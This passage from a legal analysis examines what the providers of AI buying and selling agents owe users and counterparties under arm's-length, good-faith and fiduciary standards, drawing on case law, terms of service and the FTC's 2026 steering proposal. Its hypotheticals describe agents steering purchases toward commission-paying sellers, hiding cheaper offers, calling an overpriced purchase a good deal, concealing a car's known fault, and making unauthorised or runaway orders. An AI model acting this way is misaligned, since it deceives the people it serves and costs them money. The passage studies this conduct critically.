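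The argument for silence is weakest for facts that an agent learns incidentally while working. In Case B, the agent learned of the faulty gearbox from the garage's message in the user's inbox, and nobody had paid to look for the fault in the hope of profiting from it. A duty to disclose would discourage few people from having their cars serviced. Kronman's argument therefore offers almost no support for staying silent here, and Shavell's conclusion about sellers counts against it.

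Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a compromise in which sellers must disclose what they know, but only after the contract is final. An agent could easily do this by sending the buyer the garage's report after the sale. The buyer could then repair the gearbox before it failed, but would still have overpaid for the car.

### What providers' terms say

So far the argument has been about buyers and sellers. Between users and providers, the terms of service already come close to arm's-length dealing.

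OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for their Dots' actions and for any transactions made on their behalf. Users must set appropriate limits, review what the Dots do and monitor their accounts. They must raise any purchase errors with the bank or payment company. The section on Dots includes no promise that they will look for the best price, and it does not cover payments from sellers.

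Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are similar. The user is responsible for every action Claude takes and uses the service "solely at your own risk". Anthropic offers it "as is", without warranties, and tells users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. Anthropic caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or the last six months' fees, so a user paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses if their use leads to a claim against it. The disclaimers and the cap apply only as far as the law permits, and some places don't permit all of them. The terms also forbid using Claude to deceive anyone, so a car owner who told it to lie about a gearbox would be breaking a contract with Anthropic as well as defrauding the buyer.

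In April 2026, Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the providers accepted a duty of loyalty. The terms didn't expressly deny that the provider was the user's agent, but they left most of the risk with the user through warnings, disclaimers and liability caps. Higher-priced tiers generally offered more access and capacity under the same legal terms. Some business contracts are more explicit. OpenAI's states that the company and its customers "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors".

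The lawyer Diana Stern calls this approach the *technology provider* model, in which the provider supplies a tool and the user takes the risk of using it. It is one of three models of the provider's role in Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, an account of a 2025 workshop at Stanford. Under the *fiduciary* model, the provider must put the user's interests first. Under the *contractor* model, the provider owes whatever the contract specifies, like a decorator who must use the paint the client chose but may profit from it.

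The technology provider model makes sense for most tools. Nobody expects a browser maker to refund a bad purchase. If providers had to pay for every poor choice an agent made, they would charge more or refuse to let agents buy anything expensive. Users know what they want and how much they can afford to lose, and they can set spending limits accordingly. But an agent, unlike a browser, can choose the seller. The model suits honest mistakes much better than conflicts of interest, because a spending limit doesn't protect users from an agent that favours certain sellers within that limit.

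Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the company operating an AI agent might itself be the customer's legal agent, and would then owe the customer fiduciary duties. The company can't rule this out through its terms alone, because a court would probably also look at how the customer set up and used the software. Stern and Greenwood say companies may prefer to act as independent contractors, provided the product really works that way.

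### Control through software design

If contracts leave most of the risk with users, it matters what else restrains agents. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who also wrote *AI Agents and the Law*, respond to scholars who fear that agents will get out of control, for example by ordering a thousand pizzas. They think software design already does much to prevent this.

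The law disciplines human agents mainly by penalising them afterwards, but software can often block an action before it happens. Many programs deal with a shop through an *application programming interface* (API), a fixed set of requests that the shop's server will accept. The server checks each request and rejects any that breaks its rules. If a pizza chain's server refuses orders for more than twenty pizzas, an agent can't order a thousand, even by mistake. Online shops in America, a market worth more than $1 trillion, already use such systems to verify payments and keep out unwanted bots.

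Desai and Riedl call these controls arguably stronger than the law's control over human agents. They are probably right about runaway orders, since rejecting an order prevents the loss, while a lawsuit comes only after it. But a server can reject only orders that look wrong to the shop. In Case A, the agent passes over a cheaper offer, but the shop has no reason to reject the order because it is for the right item and the payment is valid.

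Desai and Riedl acknowledge that current computer science lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest, and they want developers to use these duties when training models. They call this "soft law", meaning standards that governments don't directly enforce. A provider that earns commissions would have a financial reason to skip this training.

### The offer that the user never sees

In arm's-length dealing, people have to look after themselves, but they can't do that if they don't know there is anything to look out for. Borden discusses Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is *shallow* if the other person suspects that it exists and can ask about it. Organ's news was a shallow secret, because the tobacco seller asked whether there was any. A *deep* secret is one the other person doesn't suspect at all. Scheppele thought that keeping a deep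 secret was closer to fraud, because people "cannot protect themselves against information they cannot imagine".

The cheaper offer in Case A would be a deep secret for many users, because they asked the agent to search and assume it has shown them what it found. They could search again themselves, but then they would hardly need an agent. Anthropic's advice to confirm every action independently has the same drawback.

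Showing users everything wouldn't be much better. *Taking Information Seriously*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, warns that disclosure can distract people from more important information. An agent that compares forty offers is useful largely because its user doesn't have to read about the thirty-nine it rejected.

A user who has heard about commissions can easily tell an agent always to report the cheapest offer and any payment from the seller, and a lie in reply would violate even the arm's-length standard. But the agent may have no access to the provider's contract with the seller, and could then truthfully reply that it has no record of a commission. Even a false reply might not count as fraud if no person behind it was dishonest. The ban on lying therefore protects the user of an AI agent less than it protects someone who deals with a human broker.

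A better answer from supporters of arm's-length dealing is that users don't have to catch a disloyal agent themselves. A magazine could have ten agents buy the same item on the same afternoon and publish the prices. If a provider repeated Case A a million times, people could compare the receipts. Consumer Reports, which has long tested ordinary products, suggests independent audits of agents and thinks a provider could attract customers by accepting fiduciary duties. Stern and Greenwood also think that accepting some of these duties could give a provider a competitive advantage.

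Greenwood notes that providers of software for law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because sharing documents with them could otherwise endanger attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer out of court. Greenwood concludes that consumer providers avoid such duties by choice and could accept them.

But law firms know what protection they need and won't buy software without it. Shoppers who don't notice that they have lost $25 put much less pressure on a provider. Greenwood's survey suggests that competition had not yet done much to protect shoppers by April 2026, since none of the four products offered a duty of loyalty.

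Reputation also works better against crude steering than subtle steering. An agent that always chose the seller paying a commission would soon fail the magazine's test. An agent that did so only for users who rarely check prices might pass, because the testers' accounts wouldn't have those users' shopping histories.

### Case A at arm's length

Under this standard, the user in Case A probably has no claim. The agent stayed within its budget, and nobody lied about the cheaper offer or the provider's commission. That could change if the provider had advertised that its agent always finds the lowest price, or if the agent had described $450 as the cheapest offer. Under the contractor model, the user could also complain if the contract required the agent to choose the cheapest seller.

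Kronman's argument doesn't justify the provider's silence. The user asked for the search, and a subscription can pay for it. The commission rewards the provider for ignoring the cheaper offer, not for finding it. The provider also didn't need any research to learn about its own commission.

A better defence is that commissions can fund agents that are free to use. Some people might prefer a free agent that takes commissions to one that costs $20 a month, and arm's-length dealing lets them choose it. With the figures in Case A, though, a user who made one such purchase a month would pay an extra $25 to avoid a $20 subscription. Some users might accept that to avoid a monthly bill, but they can't compare the two prices unless they know about the commission. Arm's-length dealing doesn't require the provider to tell them.

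## The case for good faith and honest dealing

Unlike a duty of loyalty, good faith lets each side pursue its own interest. But neither side may mislead the other or, in some situations, profit from the other's ignorance. For example, a provider could earn a commission from a seller, but it couldn't let users believe it had no stake in the choice.

Countries differ on when the duty starts and how much a party must volunteer, so its value to the people in Cases A and B depends heavily on where they live.

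### Good faith within a contract

In *Market Street Associates v. Frey* (1991), the American judge Richard Posner placed good faith about halfway between a fiduciary duty and a duty merely to avoid fraud. A lease allowed the tenant to ask its landlord, a pension trust, to finance improvements. If they couldn't agree on terms, the tenant could buy the property at a price that had fallen well below market value. The tenant asked for money without mentioning this clause, the trust refused, and the tenant claimed the property.

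Posner said that people may use their superior knowledge of the market without sharing it, but they may not deliberately exploit the other side's oversight about its rights under their contract. He sent the case back for a trial on whether the tenant had meant to trick the trust, and the trust won.

The landlord and tenant already had a contract. Section 1-304 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for sales of goods and some other transactions, requires good faith in a contract's "performance and enforcement". The Code defines good faith as honesty in fact and observing reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* has a similar rule for contracts in general. These rules generally don't cover negotiations, so they could help a user who already has a contract with a provider, but not someone deciding whether to buy a car.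 English law has no general duty of good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

Canada has a clearer rule about honesty. In *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014), a company that sold education savings plans misled one of its dealers about its intentions before letting his contract expire. The Supreme Court of Canada held that parties to any contract may not lie to or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performing the contract. The court added that this duty of honest performance is not a duty of loyalty or disclosure.

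Six years later, in *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger*, the same court considered when silence breaks that duty. A group of condominiums had hired Callow's company to clear snow for two winters and could cancel on ten days' notice. In the spring they decided to cancel, but they didn't tell Callow until September. Over the summer, a board member's messages led him to expect a renewal, and he did some free landscaping in the hope of getting one. The court held that the condominiums didn't have to announce their decision early, but that they had broken their duty by helping to create a false impression and knowingly leaving it uncorrected.

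An AI agent's user also has a continuing contract, and the agent may send messages about it every day. If the agent keeps reporting that it has found "a good deal" while the provider knows that commissions decide which seller the agent picks, the provider's silence looks much like the condominiums'.

### Good faith before a contract

Under article 1112-1 of the French Civil Code, a party who knows something decisive for the other side's consent to a contract must disclose it before signing if the other side is legitimately unaware of it or is relying on that party. The information must have a direct and necessary link to the contract's content or to who the parties are. The parties can't limit or exclude this duty in their contract.

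Nobody has to share an estimate of what the thing is worth, which is a large exception to the duty. In a case decided by France's highest civil court in 2000, a woman sold 50 photographs by Édouard Baldus at auction for 1,000 francs each. Three years later she found the buyer and sold him 85 more at the same price, not knowing that Baldus was famous. The court held that the buyer had no duty to tell her. French law therefore protects some of the same bargain hunters as Kronman's theory, but still requires sellers to disclose serious faults.

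German law reaches a similar result through different rules. Section 241(2) of the German Civil Code can require each party to take account of the other's interests, and section 311(2) extends this duty to people who are still negotiating. Neither section lists what they must disclose, so the courts have decided this case by case. For example, a used-car seller must disclose an accident he knows about, even if the buyer doesn't ask, unless the damage was trivial.

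### Utmost good faith in insurance

English law has long imposed a strong duty of good faith in insurance, though it is generally hostile to such duties. In *Carter v Boehm* (1766), the governor of a British fort in Sumatra had insured it against capture by a foreign enemy. The French took the fort, and the insurer refused to pay because the governor hadn't disclosed the fort's weakness or the likelihood of an attack.

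Lord Mansfield explained that an insurer has to calculate a risk from facts that often only the insured person knows. Good faith therefore forbids either side from hiding what it privately knows in order to draw the other into a bargain. The insured governor still won his case, because the insurer in London could have found out about the general danger and had chosen to take the risk.

Parliament put the duty into a statute in 1906. People buying insurance had to volunteer every fact that would influence a prudent insurer, and if they left one out, the insurer could cancel the whole policy. This was hard on ordinary customers, who didn't know what insurers considered important. An Act of 2012 replaced the duty for consumers with a duty to take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything, so insurers now have to ask about whatever they want to know. Under an Act of 2015, businesses must still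 make a "fair presentation" of the risk, but insurers' remedies for an honest failure are usually more proportionate.

The original argument for utmost good faith applies well to an AI agent with private access to a seller's records. The reason for relaxing the duty applies less well, because an agent that has processed thousands of car listings can probably recognise that a gearbox fault matters. But private car sellers don't expect to owe the duties of an insurance applicant, and might be reluctant to use an agent if that meant taking them on.

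### Misleading omissions in consumer law

Consumer protection statutes apply a similar idea to businesses, and regulators can enforce them without waiting for a customer to sue. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material to the consumer's decisions.

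"Omission" here usually means a half-truth. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer hadn't adequately warned farmers that hot fuel could spray out of its tractors when someone opened the tank. The FTC treated this as a pure omission and declined to call it deceptive, but found it unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

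The FTC's Endorsement Guides cover hidden payments more directly. Endorsers must clearly and conspicuously disclose any connection to the seller that could affect the endorsement's credibility and that the audience wouldn't expect. The Guides explain how the FTC interprets Section 5 but are not themselves binding law. The Guides would fit an agent that recommends a product while its provider takes a commission. They fit less well if the agent buys the product and only reports "Done", because an endorsement needs some message.

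The FTC has also pursued companies whose business is comparing offers. In 2020 it accused LendEDU, a website that ranked student loans, of advertising its rankings as objective while selling higher places to lenders. The company settled for $350,000. The alleged conduct is close to Case A, although LendEDU's customers could at least see the other lenders on the list.

European rules are broader. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from leaving out material information that the average consumer needs, if the omission is likely to change the consumer's decision. Its standard of care for businesses is based partly on "the general principle of good faith". Since 2022 it has also banned search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking, including payments made as a higher commission on each sale. Britain has similar rules in the Digital Markets, Competition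 and Consumers Act 2024, under which the competition regulator can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

These consumer rules all govern businesses, so they could protect a user from a provider but would rarely apply to a person selling one old car.

### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that would apply deception law to AI systems with undisclosed aims. The law firm Steptoe explains the reasoning as follows. By marketing their systems as problem-solving tools, AI companies represent that the systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers expect this, and the FTC cites a finding that more than 90 percent of the time they accept outputs without checking them. A company that deliberately steers outputs toward another aim without telling users is therefore probably deceiving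 them.

The company's motive doesn't matter under the proposal, even if it wants to comply with state law. Hallucinations, which are errors caused by a model's technical limits, don't count as steering. According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy (2026), a company may be able to avoid liability with a disclosure prominent enough to change what users expect, but a sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

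This reasoning fits Case A well, but the FTC wrote the statement for a different purpose. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain when state laws requiring changes to AI models' "truthful outputs" conflict with Section 5. Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the order gave the FTC 90 days, but it took nearly seven months.

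The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions. It also objects to Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says pressures companies to alter accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination. In the FTC's view, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

Consumer groups, state officials and free-market lawyers criticised the proposal. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in nineteen other states and the District of Columbia told the FTC that AI outputs are never neutral, because developers shape them at every stage of training. They also argued that consumers may well expect companies to correct for unlawful bias, and that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law displaces a state law. The Consumer Federation of America (2026)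 accused the FTC of aligning itself with a political agenda.

The free speech objection came from groups that often disagree about regulation. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights organisations, asked what people would think if an agency made newspapers carry a warning whenever the agency decided they had put ideology ahead of accuracy. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, noted that the FTC declined in 2004 to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because that would have required judging the content of the news.

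Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, accepts that hidden aims can mislead consumers but thinks the FTC hasn't shown that they do. Sayyed argues that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to be enforceable promises, and that the 90 percent figure shows that people rely on AI systems but shows little about what they think developers trained the systems to do. Sayyed also objects that the FTC's examples of steering all run in one ideological direction, while it exempts some safety refusals that frustrate users just as much. Sayyed adds that a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by changing its outputs and disclosing the change.

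Most of this criticism has little force when applied to hidden commissions. Szóka and colleagues accept that product advice shaped by a secret financial interest may be deceptive, and point out that the FTC has long taken this view of search engines that don't label sponsored results. Courts also give the government more room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce, so a required disclosure such as "We earn $20 if you buy from this seller" is much easier to defend than a required warning about ideology.

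Sayyed's demand for evidence would still apply, but the FTC could meet it by asking shoppers whether they expect a buying agent to pass over a cheaper, identical item. Sayyed would also limit the policy to what people can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint. People could easily verify whether an agent followed an instruction to find the lowest price.

Riedl and Desai's phonograph buyer is a harder case. The buyer unknowingly paid extra because of a value that the agent had learned in training. The FTC's reasoning would apply if the developer had deliberately trained the agent to make such choices without telling users. But the free speech critics don't want the FTC to judge values of this kind.

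The exemption for technical limits could also become a loophole. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office warns that as the technology improves, hallucinations may eventually result from developers' design choices. The provider of a shopping agent could search only the shops that pay it and blame the narrow search on limited resources.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, and its Federal Register record gave no effective date. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to enforce Section 5, and courts could disagree with it.

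### Why good faith suits AI agents

Good faith can apply to both of an agent's main relationships. A provider can't put both the seller and the buyer of a car first, but it can deal honestly with both. The seller's agent wouldn't have to reveal that the seller needs the money by Friday. Even the French rule wouldn't require this, because the seller's urgency has no direct link to what the buyer is getting.

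The standard also doesn't require lawmakers to give software or its provider a new legal status. Contract and consumer law already apply to the people and companies involved. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that follows a person's instructions, and said nobody would ask what to do about the tool. The comparison works well when a provider instructs its agent to favour certain sellers, but it is less helpful when an agent leaves out a fault that no person knew about.

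Another advantage is that providers can't easily remove these duties through their terms of service. French law forbids it outright, and the Supreme Court of Canada lets parties adjust the duty of honest performance but not exclude it.

But terms such as "fair dealing" are vague, and providers need to know what to build. A developer can test whether an agent discloses a commission, but can't easily predict whether a court in Munich would expect the agent to mention a scratched door. Detailed rules, such as the EU's ban on hidden paid rankings, are easier to follow, but companies can find ways around them.

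### When the provider discloses its conflict

A provider can meet a duty of good faith and still have a reason to serve its users badly. Suppose the agent's approval prompt says "We may earn a commission from this seller." The user knows about the conflict, but the provider still earns more by choosing that seller, and experiments give some reason to doubt that such warnings protect people. If every major provider adopted the same sentence, users who disliked it would have no major alternative.

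The defence that commissions can pay for free agents is more convincing here than under arm's-length dealing, because the user at least knows about the commission. But a general warning doesn't tell users how much extra they are paying for a particular purchase. In Case A, the user would need to know that the agent found the identical item for $425 and that the provider earns $20 from the $450 sale.

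Few users would approve the purchase after reading that. A strict enough disclosure duty could therefore achieve nearly the same result as a duty of loyalty, at least for identical goods with different prices. It would be less effective for hotels or insurance policies, where the provider can usually find some reason to recommend the option that pays it. Users who let an agent buy without asking may also never read the disclosure.

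### Case A in good faith

An American user could argue that the provider performed its contract in bad faith. The user left the choice of seller to the agent, and courts sometimes use good faith to stop a party from abusing that kind of discretion. But courts are reluctant to override express terms, so the claim would be weaker if the contract allowed the provider to favour sellers that pay commissions.

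The FTC would have a stronger case. If the agent called the $450 offer a good deal and the provider didn't disclose the commission, that would be a half-truth. Even if the agent said nothing, the FTC could call the practice unfair. Each user loses only $25, but the FTC counts a small harm to many people as substantial, and a million such purchases would cost users $25 million. Users can't reasonably avoid a loss they can't see, and favouring the more expensive of two identical items doesn't benefit them. The provider might answer that commissions keep the agent free, but it could disclose them and still earn them.

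In the EU, the specific ban on hidden paid rankings might not apply, because the agent bought the item without showing the user any search results. The general rule on misleading omissions would still apply, since the average consumer would want to know about the cheaper offer and would probably have chosen it.

### Case B in good faith

The buyer of the car would do much better in France or Germany than in England or the United States. Suppose the owner has read the garage's message. Under French law, a serious gearbox fault is decisive information about the thing being sold, and the exception for estimates of value doesn't cover it. The owner's agent could keep quiet about a belief that the car is worth only $6,500, but would have to disclose the fault that makes it worth so little. A German court would probably also expect the seller to disclose the fault without being asked.

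In England and most of the United States, the buyer would have to rely on the exceptions to the right to stay silent, because the general duty of good faith, where there is one, applies only once there is a contract. Consumer law wouldn't usually help either, since the owner isn't a business. Lawmakers would need to extend the duty to private sales to change this.

If the owner never opened the message, even the French duty may not apply, because it covers only what a party knows. English insurance law has a more useful rule in the Insurance Act 2015, which makes a business buying insurance responsible for what a reasonable search of the information available to it should have revealed. A similar rule for car sales would be harsh on an owner who had to read ten years of email, but much less harsh on one whose agent could search the inbox for "gearbox" in a few seconds.

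## The case for fiduciary duties on providers

A fiduciary duty would go further than good faith by requiring a provider to put the user's interest first, unless the user gave informed consent to something else. The provider couldn't satisfy the duty just by being honest about its own interest in a purchase. Most arguments for this duty start from the law on human agents, which courts developed for people who spend someone else's money without that person watching.

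### What a human agent owes

Sections 8.01 to 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) set out the duty of loyalty. An agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency relationship, and several narrower rules follow from this duty.

Under section 8.02, an agent may not take a material benefit, whether a bribe or an ordinary commission, from a third party in connection with work for the principal unless the principal has agreed to it. Section 8.03 stops an agent from dealing with the principal as an adverse party, or on behalf of one, so an estate agent can't secretly buy a client's house. This rule would be awkward for Amazon if the company became its shoppers' legal agent, since it sells many of the products on its site itself.

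Section 8.04, which forbids competing with the principal, matters mainly to businesses. Section 8.05 protects the principal's property and confidential information, so a provider that learned a user's reservation price to negotiate for them couldn't pass the figure to retailers or use it to decide which offers to show.

Section 8.11 also requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to volunteer material facts to the principal. *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) discusses a 1926 house sale in Nebraska in which the law professor Warren Seavey offered $500 more than the owner's reservation price, and the estate agent kept the $500. If the agent worked for the owner, he should have told her about the full offer. If he worked only for Seavey, he should have told Seavey that she would accept less. A buyer's AI agent could easily come across similar information, such as an old listing with a lower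 asking price.

The duty extends to the agent's own mistakes. In *Merrill Lynch v. Cheng* (1990), a stockbroker bought more options than a customer had asked for, and their value fell. The broker told the customer to sell them or put in more money. The court held that this wasn't enough, because the broker hadn't mentioned the customer's right to reject the unauthorised purchase. A provider whose agent ordered the wrong laptop might similarly have to tell the user about any right to cancel.

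These duties can become impossible to fulfil when one agent acts for both sides. In *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood* (2005), a firm of English solicitors represented both the seller and the buyer of a building site. The firm had lent the buyer his deposit and knew that he had recently left prison after a fraud conviction, but told the seller neither fact. Whether or not it told the seller about the conviction, the firm would have been disloyal to one of its clients.

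Meta could be in the same position when one Muse user sells to another. Under section 8.06, an agent who acts for both sides must tell each side so and disclose other facts that would reasonably affect their judgement. If Meta were the legal agent of both people in Case B, it would have a duty to tell the buyer about the gearbox and a duty of confidentiality to the seller.

### Informed consent

Principals can agree to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Under section 8.06, the agent must seek this consent in good faith, deal fairly and disclose all material facts that it knows or should know. The consent must cover a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. DeMott adds that open-ended advance consent has no effect.

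Suppose a provider writes in its terms of service that it "may receive compensation from partners". This clause would probably fail the test because it doesn't specify which sellers pay or how much, and it covers every purchase the user will ever make. A user could validly agree to something narrower, such as a 5 percent commission on hotel bookings when no other site offers the same room for less. The provider would then have to keep to that condition.

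### Why the user needn't prove a loss

In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a racehorse's owner pays a jockey $500 to ride in a race. A gambler who has bet on the horse promises the jockey $5,000 if it wins. The horse wins, and the jockey keeps both payments without telling the owner. The jockey has breached the duty of loyalty, even though everyone involved wanted the horse to win. DeMott explains that the owner might not have wanted to exhaust the horse before its next race, and the $5,000 could have affected how the jockey understood the owner's instructions.

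A disloyal agent has to give up any profit made from the disloyalty, even if the principal came out ahead, and some courts also take away the agent's fee. The rule is strict because agents' decisions often involve judgement, which makes them hard for courts to second-guess, and because disloyal agents can usually hide what they have done. If principals had to prove a loss, an agent might take a secret payment in the hope that they couldn't.

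This rule is especially useful for hotels and other options that aren't identical, because a court applying the duty of loyalty would only have to find out whether the provider was taking a commission and whether the user had agreed to it. It wouldn't have to decide which hotel was best.

The disadvantage is that the rule also applies to fairly harmless arrangements. If every seller paid the provider the same $20 commission, the provider would have no reason to prefer one seller to another, though it would still have a reason to get the user to buy something. The provider would need consent anyway.

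### From information fiduciaries to AI agents

The idea of treating technology companies as fiduciaries predates AI agents. According to TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, the legal scholar Ian Kerr wrote in 2001 that some online services already had fiduciary relationships with their users. The law professor Jack Balkin later developed the idea into a theory of *information fiduciaries*, first on the blog Balkinization (2014) and then in a longer article.

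Doctors and lawyers learn private facts about people who depend on them, and the law stops them from using those facts against their patients and clients. Balkin thought that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users similar duties. In the definition quoted in *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020), an information fiduciary is a person or business that has taken on special duties about the information it obtains through a relationship. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) also wanted privacy rules that would survive a free speech challenge. A company has a weaker free speech claim to disclose someone's secrets if it learned them in a relationship of trust.

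In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on this idea, but it didn't become law. The best-known criticism came the following year from Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium*, a short summary of their longer article. Their main example was Facebook. Its directors already owed duties to shareholders, and what was good for users would often be bad for shareholders, because only advertisers paid the company. Facebook also didn't exercise professional judgement for each user, as a doctor does, and it didn't need to track people across the internet to run a social network. Fiduciary law also assumes that people understand the relationship they are agreeing to, but surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it classified their interests.

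The full article, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, also warns that lawmakers who made platforms into fiduciaries might become complacent about the platforms' market power and business models, and give up on stronger regulation.

Supporters have also worried that the idea is vague. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who favour a duty of loyalty, acknowledged in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) that nobody could judge whether such a duty was a good idea without knowing what it would require.

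In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2020) replied that the conflict with shareholders doesn't exist in law. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required Facebook to be loyal to users, directors who deliberately ignored it could be personally liable, even if shareholders gained. Financial firms have long had both shareholders and duties to clients. Tuch also argued that a company's self-interest is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, since people most need protection when the other side is tempted to take advantage of them. But he agreed that supporters needed to define the duties more specifically.

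Tuch's reply addresses the legal conflict better than the commercial one. Directors can't lawfully order a breach, but a company that depends on advertising revenue still has a reason to interpret its duties to users as narrowly as it can.

Khan and Pozen's other criticisms apply less to AI agents than they did to Facebook. An agent carries out individual tasks for one person, and it can't sort an inbox without reading it. Some users also pay a subscription, which gives the provider a reason to serve them that Facebook didn't have. The problem with consent remains, because few users know how their agent ranks sellers. The warning about complacency also still applies, because making Amazon a fiduciary would leave it both running a shop and choosing what to buy for its customers.

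### Marketing as the source of the duty

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that Balkin's proposal failed because it targeted the wrong kind of company. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, meaningful delegation of a task, and a person made vulnerable by trust. Digital platforms lack these features. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, which encourages people to delegate tasks to these systems and trust them.

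Only some AI systems would create a fiduciary duty. A court would look at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. Judges have long recognised new fiduciary relationships from such facts, so Marks thinks they could start doing so for AI now, without new legislation. He also thinks this approach fills a gap in the work of Ayres and Balkin, who would apply fiduciary standards to AI that performs fiduciary functions but don't examine when those standards attach.

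If an agent tells its user "I only work for you", that statement could help create a fiduciary duty, even if none of the deployer's employees wrote it. The duty would fall on the deployer and cover only what the system had undertaken to do. It would forbid kickbacks, and the deployer couldn't disclaim it in standard terms of service.

Muse is a plausible candidate for a fiduciary duty, since Meta calls it a personal agent and advertises that it can get users a better price for their cars. But a company could respond to Marks's test by changing its marketing. If the sign-up screen said prominently that the agent takes commissions and works for the company, users would have less reason to trust it, and the argument for a duty would be weaker. Users would then get disclosure but not loyalty. Two companies whose agents did the same work could also owe different duties because one advertised more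 boldly.

### Design as an undertaking

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, draws on fiduciary law to make an ethical argument that bases the duty on how the product works. It begins with the power of developers, Lange's term for whichever company controls the system, to make choices that affect users' central interests. Users can't check those choices or protect themselves against them, and they come to rely on the system over months of use.

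Power of this kind alone doesn't make someone a fiduciary, since employers have discretion over their employees' interests without being their fiduciaries. Lange thinks there must also be an *undertaking*, an express or implied commitment to act in another person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Developers make this commitment by designing assistants that seem attentive to users' interests and encourage users to rely on them. Fiduciary law can treat the commitment as binding even if the developer disclaims it in the contract.

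A fiduciary provider would owe its users four duties. Loyalty forbids the provider to put its own interests above the user's. Care requires it to look for harms that users can't detect, so it can't excuse a harm by saying it didn't know. Good faith limits the purposes for which it may change the system, and candour requires it to disclose material facts at the start and whenever they change. OpenAI, for example, takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. If it started to, candour would require it to warn users beforehand, and good faith would require a reason consistent with what users reasonably expected.

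Lange borrows a sequence from fiduciary law for handling conflicts of interest. The company must eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise it, so that it doesn't affect decisions, and if that is also impossible, it must stop the activity. Lange worries most about assistants trained to keep people engaged, because the company's interest is then hard to separate from the training itself. Commissions are easier to deal with, because a provider can refuse them or keep all information about them from the software that ranks offers.

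Lange's theory fits an agent that someone has used for a year better than one they installed yesterday. The strength of the undertaking depends on what the system is for, how much personal information it invites and how long people are meant to use it. A general assistant that people use for months would qualify, but a tool for a single session might not. This distinction seems odd for shopping, because a new user who overpays by $25 has lost as much as a long-time user who does the same. Lange's proposals concern how companies should organise themselves, so they don't cover what a court should award either user.

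### A statute modelled on pension law

Genasci Smith and colleagues, whose Stanford brief also appeared in August 2026, want Congress to create the duty, with agency law as a template. They propose four obligations for developers and deployers:

1. Disclose any material commercial relationship, such as a referral fee, that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. Don't let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
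3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The rule on steering is looser than section 8.02, which forbids a secret commission regardless of its effect. The rule on data is close to section 8.05. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare a provider that collects competitive intelligence from its users' purchases to a lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information. The lawyer breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing.

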